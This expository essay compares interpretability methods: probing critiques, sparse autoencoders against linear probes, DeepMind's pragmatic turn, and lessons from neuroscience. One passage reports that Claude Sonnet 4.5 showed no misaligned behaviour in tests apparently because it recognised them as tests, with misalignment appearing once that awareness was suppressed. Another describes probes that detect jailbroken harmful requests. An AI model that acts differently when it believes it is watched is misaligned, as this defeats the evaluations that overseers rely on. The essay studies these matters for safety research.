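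A method that solves a problem in one column may also work in another. For example, if the output is max(*a*, *b*) and both activations are 1, setting either one to 0 changes nothing. Patching one component at a time therefore gives both a score of zero, although the output needs at least one of them. Circuit researchers encounter this problem because other parts of a language model can compensate for a disabled component. The Shapley value, from game theory, addresses it by averaging what a component adds to every possible combination of the others. Here *a* adds 1 when *b* is off and 0 when *b* is on, so each gets ½. Researchers were applying Shapley values to input features by 2017, to training data by 2019 and to neurons by 2020. In all these uses, *n* components have 2ⁿ combinations, so researchers have to rely on samples for large models.

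Zhang and colleagues also treat the gaps in their fuller version of this table as research proposals. For example, methods for inputs and training data use second derivatives, which describe how a slope changes, while component methods hardly use them. Filling a gap may not help, however. In the min(*a*, 1) example, the curve is flat at 3, so the second derivative is also zero and would not correct the estimate.

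The theoretical unification is also incomplete. Earlier work had shown that eight methods for scoring inputs all fit a simple model to a complicated one near a given input. Zhang and colleagues suggest that something similar holds for training data and components, but they offer this as a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that sparse autoencoders fall outside their three techniques. They also discuss the view that the fields did well to develop separately because each has its own aims and its own alternatives to compare against. Researchers who score components will want to compare their results with network pruning, while those who score training data will want to compare theirs with other ways of selecting data. Zhang and colleagues reply that this doesn't rule out borrowing between fields, which seems right. Shared formulas make borrowing possible, but it takes a result like Hanna's to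 show that borrowing a particular idea was worthwhile.

### What a probe can and cannot show

The most useful lesson from older research on probing is a warning that a network may not use the information a probe can read from it. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and later layers read only the first. If the second happens to be 1 for nouns and 0 for other words, a probe on this layer will identify nouns perfectly, but setting that neuron to zero will not change the network's output.

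A powerful probe may also learn the task itself instead of detecting what the network has learned. John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised control tasks in 2019 to detect this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On the language model ELMo, a linear probe and a small neural network probe both identified parts of speech with about 97% accuracy. The linear probe's selectivity was about 26 percentage points and the neural network probe's was less than 5, so the neural network probe's high accuracy was poor evidence of what ELMo had learned.

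In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues used amnesic probing to test whether a model uses the properties that probes find in it. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the direction it relied on from the activations, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the property. Then they ran the rest of the model on the altered activations and checked whether its word predictions got worse. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Removing part-of-speech information from the language model BERT made its predictions much worse, but removing information about where phrases begin and end made little difference. How well a probe could read a property did not predict how much removing that property worsened the model's predictions.

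Saphra and Wiegreffe treat sparse autoencoders as unsupervised probes that are open to many of these criticisms. A researcher typically names a dictionary entry by reading the texts that activate it, which establishes only a correlation. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that recent proposals to validate entries by causal intervention resemble what Elazar's group and others had done for probes.

Comparisons with random networks have a similar history. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps barely changed after they randomised the network's weights. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that in the same period many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and found that automated interpretability scores were much the same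 as for trained models. The criticism that mechanistic interpretability repeats earlier work is fair here, because this check was standard advice for probes well before sparse autoencoders became popular.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

By 2025 mechanistic researchers were running comparisons of this kind on their own tools. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), with Nanda as senior author, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page. They trained ordinary probes on the activations of Google's model Gemma 2 9B, and other probes on the few dictionary entries that differed most between the two classes. They expected the dictionary entries to help when data were scarce or unreliable, because each entry is supposed to represent a meaningful concept.

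To keep the comparison fair, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who picks the best of five standard methods on validation data, and asked whether adding autoencoder probes to the options would improve results on fresh test data. With plentiful data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoder probes gave no average improvement with few examples or unbalanced classes, and in a direct comparison they did no better when some labels were wrong. They often did worse when the test data differed in kind from the training data. One autoencoder entry detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.) When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUC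 fell to 0.64 because the entry did not respond to the French phrase.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why an earlier Anthropic study, which pooled information from every token of a text, had found a small advantage for autoencoders. When they pooled in the same way, autoencoder probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%, against baselines that read only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use the whole text. Much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline, a problem that control tasks had exposed in probing six years earlier.

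In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and also steering, which means changing a model's activations to bring a chosen concept into its answers. They used a published list of autoencoder labels to choose 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models, and generated 144 training examples per concept for the supervised methods. A language model scored the steered answers from 0 to 2 on each of fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low.

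| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder entry chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |

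Using labelled examples to choose the autoencoder entry closed most of the gap in detection, so bad labels explain much of the autoencoders' poor detection results, as Wu and colleagues concede. This selection method did not improve steering. The detection task was also not very demanding, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Integrated gradients, an older method, did worse than guessing at detection, but detection is quite different from the circuit analysis it does well.

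The linear probe has nearly the best detection score but one of the worst steering scores. If one neuron carries a signal plus noise, *s* + *n*, and another carries only the noise, *n*, the best probe subtracts the second from the first. Its direction is then (1, −1), but the signal lies along (1, 0), so steering along the probe's direction also changes a neuron that doesn't carry the signal. Stefan Haufe and colleagues made this point about decoding brain activity in 2014, and it may partly explain why the probe steers poorly.

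At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested probes on a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks absent from the training data. They used 4,046 training examples and 3,850 test examples from different sources. An ordinary linear probe reached an AUC above 0.999 on the test data. No single dictionary entry could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 entries could, but they performed worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

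Part of the trouble was that the autoencoder lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on its reconstruction of the activations, the AUC on unfamiliar data was about 0.05 lower than with the original activations. They were unsure how far to generalise from this. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not yield a short list of relevant entries. But together with the other negative results, the finding was enough for the team to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

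### The pragmatic turn and the case for discovery

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced a wider change of direction that it had made over the previous year. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives up complete reverse engineering as the main goal in favour of problems that matter for safety. It recommends measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete tests that stand in for the real aim, and starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering and probing. The team regretted spending much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations, because nobody knew what a given error meant for practical use. Kantamneni and colleagues had found no statistically significant improvement in probing across eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Their companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE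 Probing*, also warns that reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness.

Google DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic researchers computed a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8% of cases. Autoencoders did not do better than this vector. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used the same example to argue for testing methods on concrete tasks. Saphra and Wiegreffe link steering vectors like this one to the arithmetic NLP researchers did with word vectors in 2013.

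Some AI safety researchers objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have planned them around a useful task. The DeepMind team leaves room for exploration but wants it to lead to a testable prediction within a limited time. It argues that one more researcher would probably achieve more outside ambitious reverse engineering, but doesn't claim that such work is useless.

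The best defence of sparse autoencoders is that they can find concepts nobody has thought to label. A supervised probe can't, because it needs labelled examples. These comparisons don't test that ability, since they all begin with a concept someone has already named. Researchers have used autoencoders to discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that models plan ahead. Smith and colleagues also benefited from this ability. In an early version of their experiment, one of the autoencoder entries that best separated harmful from harmless requests detected question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other accidental differences before training the linear probes, so the probes' better results were partly due to the autoencoder.

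Researchers can sometimes make such discoveries with simpler tools too. Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder to discover that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, then reached the same conclusion by looking at which tokens most strongly activated an ordinary probe. But someone had to choose the two classes before training that probe, and it yields only one broad pattern, while an autoencoder can separate many. Discovery therefore remains the strongest argument for autoencoders, although it is harder to score than classification and the evidence is mostly individual cases.

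A result from May 2026 improves the autoencoders' record on steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched dictionary entries to the tags that users had given their posts on the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange. They kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. On AxBench's scale, the selected entries came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but remained behind prompting. These scores aren't strictly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, because the concepts were different and prompting also scored better on them. Surprisingly, a filter that selected entries for their causal effect on the output added little. Entries chosen only for matching the tags could already steer the model, so in this case the entries that could be used to read a concept could largely also be used to steer with it. However, finding those entries required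 labelled posts, which removed the one clear advantage that autoencoders have over probes.

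## What neuroscience offers and where it falls short

Mechanistic interpretability researchers have been open about their debt to neuroscience. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) notes that leaders in mechanistic interpretability have sometimes described it as the neuroscience of artificial networks. It is less clear whether neuroscience has lessons that these researchers have not yet absorbed, and how much work those lessons would have saved.

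### Matching methods

Most of the pairs below come from a comparison by Mineault and colleagues, whose roadmap covers how brain research might make AI safer.

| Neuroscience | Artificial networks | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-voxel pattern analysis | Linear probes | Very close |
| Representational similarity analysis | Centred kernel alignment | Nearly the same mathematics |
| Tuning curves | Varying one property of the input and recording a unit | Close, but brains are noisy |
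| Lesions and temporary silencing | Ablation (switching a component off) | Same logic, different side effects |
| Mixed selectivity | Polysemantic neurons | Same observation, different theory |
| Analysis of recurrent dynamics | Little equivalent in current language models | Loose |

Multi-voxel pattern analysis decodes information from a brain scan in the same way that a probe decodes it from a layer. In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues showed people pictures of faces, houses and other objects, and could tell which category a person was looking at from the pattern of activity across many voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures. A voxel averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas a probe gets exact activations, but both methods rely on the same reasoning and share the same weakness, which is that the brain or model may not use the information they decode.

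Representational similarity analysis compares two systems without matching up their neurons. The researcher shows both systems the same pictures, measures how far apart the responses to each pair of pictures are, and correlates the two lists of distances. Machine learning researchers more often use centred kernel alignment, and Alex Williams showed in 2024 that the two methods are equivalent if the distances are squared and centred in the same way. Neither method helps with the disentanglement problem, because rotating a representation leaves every distance unchanged. A network with one neuron for size and one for brightness would match its rotated, polysemantic version perfectly.

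Neuroscientists call neurons that respond to combinations of things "mixed selective". This is the same observation as polysemanticity, but neuroscientists usually explain it differently. Suppose an animal must respond when exactly one of two signals, *a* and *b*, is on. No threshold on a weighted sum of *a* and *b* can do this, because the sum would have to be above the threshold for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and below it for (0, 0) and (1, 1), yet both pairs of points have the same average. With a third neuron *c* that fires only when both signals are on, the task becomes possible, since *a* + *b* − 2*c* is 1 when exactly one signal is on and 0 otherwise.

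Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported in 2013 that many neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys mix task variables nonlinearly, as *c* does. The mixing gave the population's activity more dimensions, and the number of dimensions fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. On this theory, mixing is useful in itself because it lets later neurons compute more with a simple sum, whereas in superposition it is a drawback of storing more features. A neuron that computes *a* + *b* is polysemantic too, but it would not help the animal. Neuroscience thus supplies a rival to the superposition hypothesis, and researchers can test it by checking whether later layers depend on the mixture.

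### The case for borrowing

Advocates of borrowing from neuroscience recommend its standards of explanation more than any particular tool. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) criticises many studies for finding a component that affects a behaviour and treating its location as the explanation. Its example is factual recall. Researchers had located facts in the middle layers of a GPT model, but Peter Hase and colleagues found that a fact's location did not indicate where to edit the model to change it.

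Vilas and colleagues want an explanation at four levels, extending a scheme that David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed for the brain in 1976. The first level is the problem, which here is to supply the missing attribute given a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital". The second is an algorithm for solving it. "France" might raise the scores of Paris, the euro and the French language, while "capital" raises those of Paris, Rome and Tokyo, so Paris has the highest total. The third is the set of basic operations, here a memory in which one vector detects a pattern and a paired vector adds the associated information. The fourth is the parts of the network that carry out those operations.

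The next step is a severe test, one that would probably expose the hypothesis if it were false. If a layer stores facts in such a memory, some of its vectors should respond to the subject, and the vectors paired with them should promote the subject's attributes. An untrained network should show no such pattern. Researchers should then study conditions that change the behaviour. A model may fail to name a capital because it never learned it or because the prompt was awkward, and a good account would distinguish the two failures. Finally, researchers should check that the mechanism holds across subjects, random seeds and model sizes. Whenever one level of the account changes, they should revise the others.

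Vilas and colleagues also draw a warning from the Human Connectome Project and similar efforts to map the brain's connections in detail. Supporters of these projects hoped that explanations of thought would emerge from the maps, but critics say the results fell well short. The lesson for anyone reverse engineering a network from its smallest parts is that choosing the parts already involves assumptions. This advice is sensible, but there is little evidence that it would have helped. On factual recall, Vilas and colleagues say only that working out the algorithm might have led to better predictions about editing.

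Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, break the problem down further. They begin with a principle about measurement, that researchers should always ask how much a finding depends on the method. The choice of replacement value in activation patching is a familiar example. Five principles of inference follow:

- treat the choice of what to study (neurons, features, circuits or whole populations) as a hypothesis;
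- separate the information a network holds from the information it uses;
- separate the fact that a component matters from what it does;
- work out how the components depend on one another;
- look for what stays the same across conditions, and use it to reconsider the original choice.

An experiment in mice illustrates the fourth principle. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex hold the plan. In 2016 Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, and its activity soon returned to the course it had been on. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the end of the wait. Each side could evidently maintain the plan and restore it to the other, which no experiment on one side alone could have shown. Circuit researchers have the same difficulty with backup components, and they can address it the same way, by silencing parts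 together as well as separately.

The fifth is relevant to the instability of sparse autoencoders. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gleb Gerasimov and others in which individual features varied between training runs, but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Individual features may therefore be the wrong thing to study.

### Songbirds and attention heads

Hu and colleagues illustrate their third principle, the difference between mattering and having a particular role, with a comparison from a 2015 study of zebra finches by Timothy Otchy and colleagues. Temporarily silencing a brain region called Nif badly degraded the birds' songs, which suggests that Nif produces part of the song. But birds with permanent damage to Nif recovered within days. Otchy's group traced the discrepancy to HVC, a song-control region that receives signals from Nif. The sudden loss of signals from Nif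 disturbed HVC, and the song returned as HVC's activity went back to normal.

The silencing experiment shows that HVC cannot work normally just after losing its input from Nif, but not that Nif contains the instructions for the song. The recovery does not show that Nif contributed nothing in a healthy bird, since HVC may have adjusted to the loss.

In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed single attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, from language models of several families and sizes. They found that later components partly made up for the loss. This "self-repair" varied a great deal between prompts, and on some it overcompensated.

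Some of the repair comes from rescaling. Before predicting a word, a model rescales its final vector to a standard length. Suppose the standard length is 1, the vector is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the first number supports the right answer. After rescaling, that support is 3/5 = 0.60. A head that contributed (1, 0) accounts for 0.20 of it. Without the head, the vector is (2, 4), which has length 4.47, and the support is 0.45. The support has fallen by 0.15 rather than 0.20, so rescaling has repaired about a quarter of the damage, although no other component has changed. Rushing and Nanda found that this effect could restore up to 30% of a head's direct contribution. They traced another part of the repair to neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and cancel less when the head is removed.

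The two cases are only loosely similar. Silencing Nif made it look more important for song than it was, while self-repair makes a head look less important than it is. The finches recovered over days as their brains changed, whereas the model's weights are fixed and the compensation happens within a single run. A closer equivalent of the finch problem is an ablation that sets an activation to an unusual value, such as zero, and disrupts later layers that were not trained on such values. Both cases still show that the effect of removing a part depends on how the rest of the system responds.

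Network researchers can also separate a head's direct effect from the repair by later components, which Otchy's group could not do. They remove the head while holding every later component at its original activation, and measure the direct effect. Then they let the later components respond and measure again, and the difference is the repair. Neither measurement shows what the head does. If the head copies names, changing the name in the prompt should change its output, but changing the verb should not.

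In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues removed the attention heads that supply a name in GPT-2 small and saw backup heads take over. They could have learned of this problem from the 2015 finch paper, but they discovered it in the course of an ordinary experiment.

### How much time would it have saved?

Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability has little left to import from neuroscience because it has already taken most of what is useful. The ideas that networks represent things, that many neurons can share a representation, and that abstract representations build on simpler ones came from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the study of thought through simple networks. Researchers who show the examples that most activate a neuron are using roughly the method David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used to study the visual cortex in 1959. The two fields also have similar standards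 for a worthwhile finding, which were met both by a neuron in a human brain that responds to Jennifer Aniston and by one in an artificial network that responds to Donald Trump.

Sharkey calls this inheritance unfortunate because computational neuroscience has made slow progress. He also thinks neuroscientists emphasize activity too much and the strength of connections too little, possibly because synapses are hard to measure, but the weights of an artificial network can be read directly. His group tries to split these weights into components so that any one input needs as few components as possible. The habit of starting from activations, which came from neuroscience, may have delayed this sort of work.

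Neuroscientists had described mixed selectivity since perhaps 1998, yet polysemantic neurons caused what Sharkey calls a crisis in mechanistic interpretability, with little visible progress for several years before 2022. The eventual remedy, sparse dictionary learning, came from vision research in the 1990s. Sharkey said that more familiarity with neuroscience might have saved some time but not a huge amount, though he gave no estimate. He added that mechanistic interpretability has since largely overtaken neuroscience as a source of ideas. Researchers who knew about sparse coding would still have had to do the engineering needed to apply it to billions of activations.

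One commenter with a background in neuroscience doubted that mechanistic interpretability is especially close to neuroscience. The commenter argued that increasing or decreasing something to see what happens is the most basic experiment in any science, so the use of lesions in one field and ablations in the other is weak evidence that interpretability took its methods from neuroscience. Many of the shared concepts also date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped so much that it is hard to credit any one of them. The commenter found some narrower parallels more convincing, such as reducing activity to a few dimensions and looking for cycles in it.

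Another objected that Sharkey had left out explainable AI, the general study of how to explain a model's decisions. Its literature already discussed many of the failures that mechanistic researchers later ran into, and reading it would be easier than reading neuroscience. The problems with saliency maps and probes support this point. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) also treats both neuron analysis and circuit tracing as explainable AI.

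### A microprocessor with a known answer

The same commenter recommended a 2017 paper by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who asked whether neuroscience's methods work on a system people already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor used in the Apple I. They simulated all 3,510 transistors while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the three games as its behaviours.

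First they removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. About 45% of the removals made no difference and about as many stopped all three games. Some stopped only one, so a careless researcher could have concluded that certain transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. These transistors actually carry out small operations, such as part of an addition, that are unrelated to any particular game. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it. Reducing the activity to a few dimensions did recover some real signals, including the processor's clock. None of the analyses revealed how the processor is organised, which was already documented.

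Poor access to the brain does not fully explain neuroscience's slow progress, because better access does not help much without a good hypothesis about what the parts compute. Mineault and colleagues note that an AI researcher can read every weight and activation and replace any of them, which is far beyond what anyone can do with an animal. But Jonas and Kording had complete, noiseless recordings and could remove any part, and the standard methods still failed.

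Their result applies only partly to language models. The instructions for Donkey Kong were in the program, not in the processor, so removing transistors could not have located the game. A language model's weights contain both general mechanisms and information about particular tasks, so an ablation can find something specific to a task. Activation patching is also more precise than removal, because it can test what information a component carries.

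The test has proved easy to copy. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, which turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Anyone can then check whether an interpretability method recovers the program. Vilas and colleagues ask for this kind of severe test.

### Findings in each direction

The best candidate for a discovery about language-processing networks that neuroscience's methods made possible comes from recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update an internal state. In 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak published a method for finding the states at which such a network comes to rest and describing how it behaves near them. Niru Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and others applied the method in 2019 to networks that judge whether a review is positive.

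They found that the resting states lay roughly along a line. A positive word pushes the state one way along it and a negative word the other way. A push in most other directions soon fades. If half of it remains after each word, for example, less than a thousandth is left after ten. Almost all of a push along the line remains, so the network can add up the evidence from a whole review. Two years earlier, Alec Radford and colleagues had found a single neuron that tracked sentiment in another recurrent network. That showed where the information was, but not how a network could accumulate and keep it.

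Transformers have no single state that they update in this way, so the method doesn't transfer easily. Mineault and colleagues suggest trying it on state-space models, a newer design that has one. They also concede that interpretability researchers may already have absorbed many of neuroscience's insights. Hu and colleagues give no example of a neuroscience method revealing something about a transformer that existing tools had missed. In *Model reduction as interpretability*, a neuroscientist who was moving into AI safety proposes another modelling technique, but is unsure whether it applies.

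Tools also move from AI to neuroscience. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes work at Harvard on a kind of sparse autoencoder for recordings of brain cells. The method treats a neuron's activity as a sum of a few response shapes, each starting at a particular moment with a particular strength. Dopamine neurons, for example, respond both to how striking an event is and to how valuable it is, and the two responses overlap in time. The method separated them in single neurons on single trials, whereas older techniques work with averages or with trends across many cells. It also picked out responses to individual whisker movements and puffs of odour. Ba says the work came before sparse autoencoders became popular for language models, so the two fields seem to have developed similar tools independently. He also points out that a person still has to label the components and that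 nobody knows whether they are the true ones, problems shared by users of sparse autoencoders for language models.

In 2025, Laurence Freeman and colleagues trained a transformer to work out what a mouse was seeing from activity in its visual cortex, then added a sparse autoencoder to the transformer. The transformer's performance held up, and some of the autoencoder's dictionary entries responded to recognisable properties such as the orientation of a pattern. Switching off the entries for a property made the transformer worse at handling it. These results explain the transformer, but the mouse's brain may handle orientation differently. Two Brown University researchers said in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026) that large models could transform neuroscience, but only if scientists better understand how the models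 work.

A citation analysis by Renato Duarte, in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), suggests that this exchange is typical. Neuroscience takes mostly tools from AI, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte finds that the connection is growing but narrow. A commentary in The Transmitter's *Machine learning* section replies that citations may understate neuroscience's influence. This is plausible, since few people cite a source for an idea as familiar as distributed representation.

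Sussillo has worked in both AI and neuroscience, at Google Brain, Meta and Stanford. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with him from October, suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still have insights to offer AI in the long term. Interpretability research already provides some support for the short-term claim, since sparse autoencoders have helped to untangle neural recordings.
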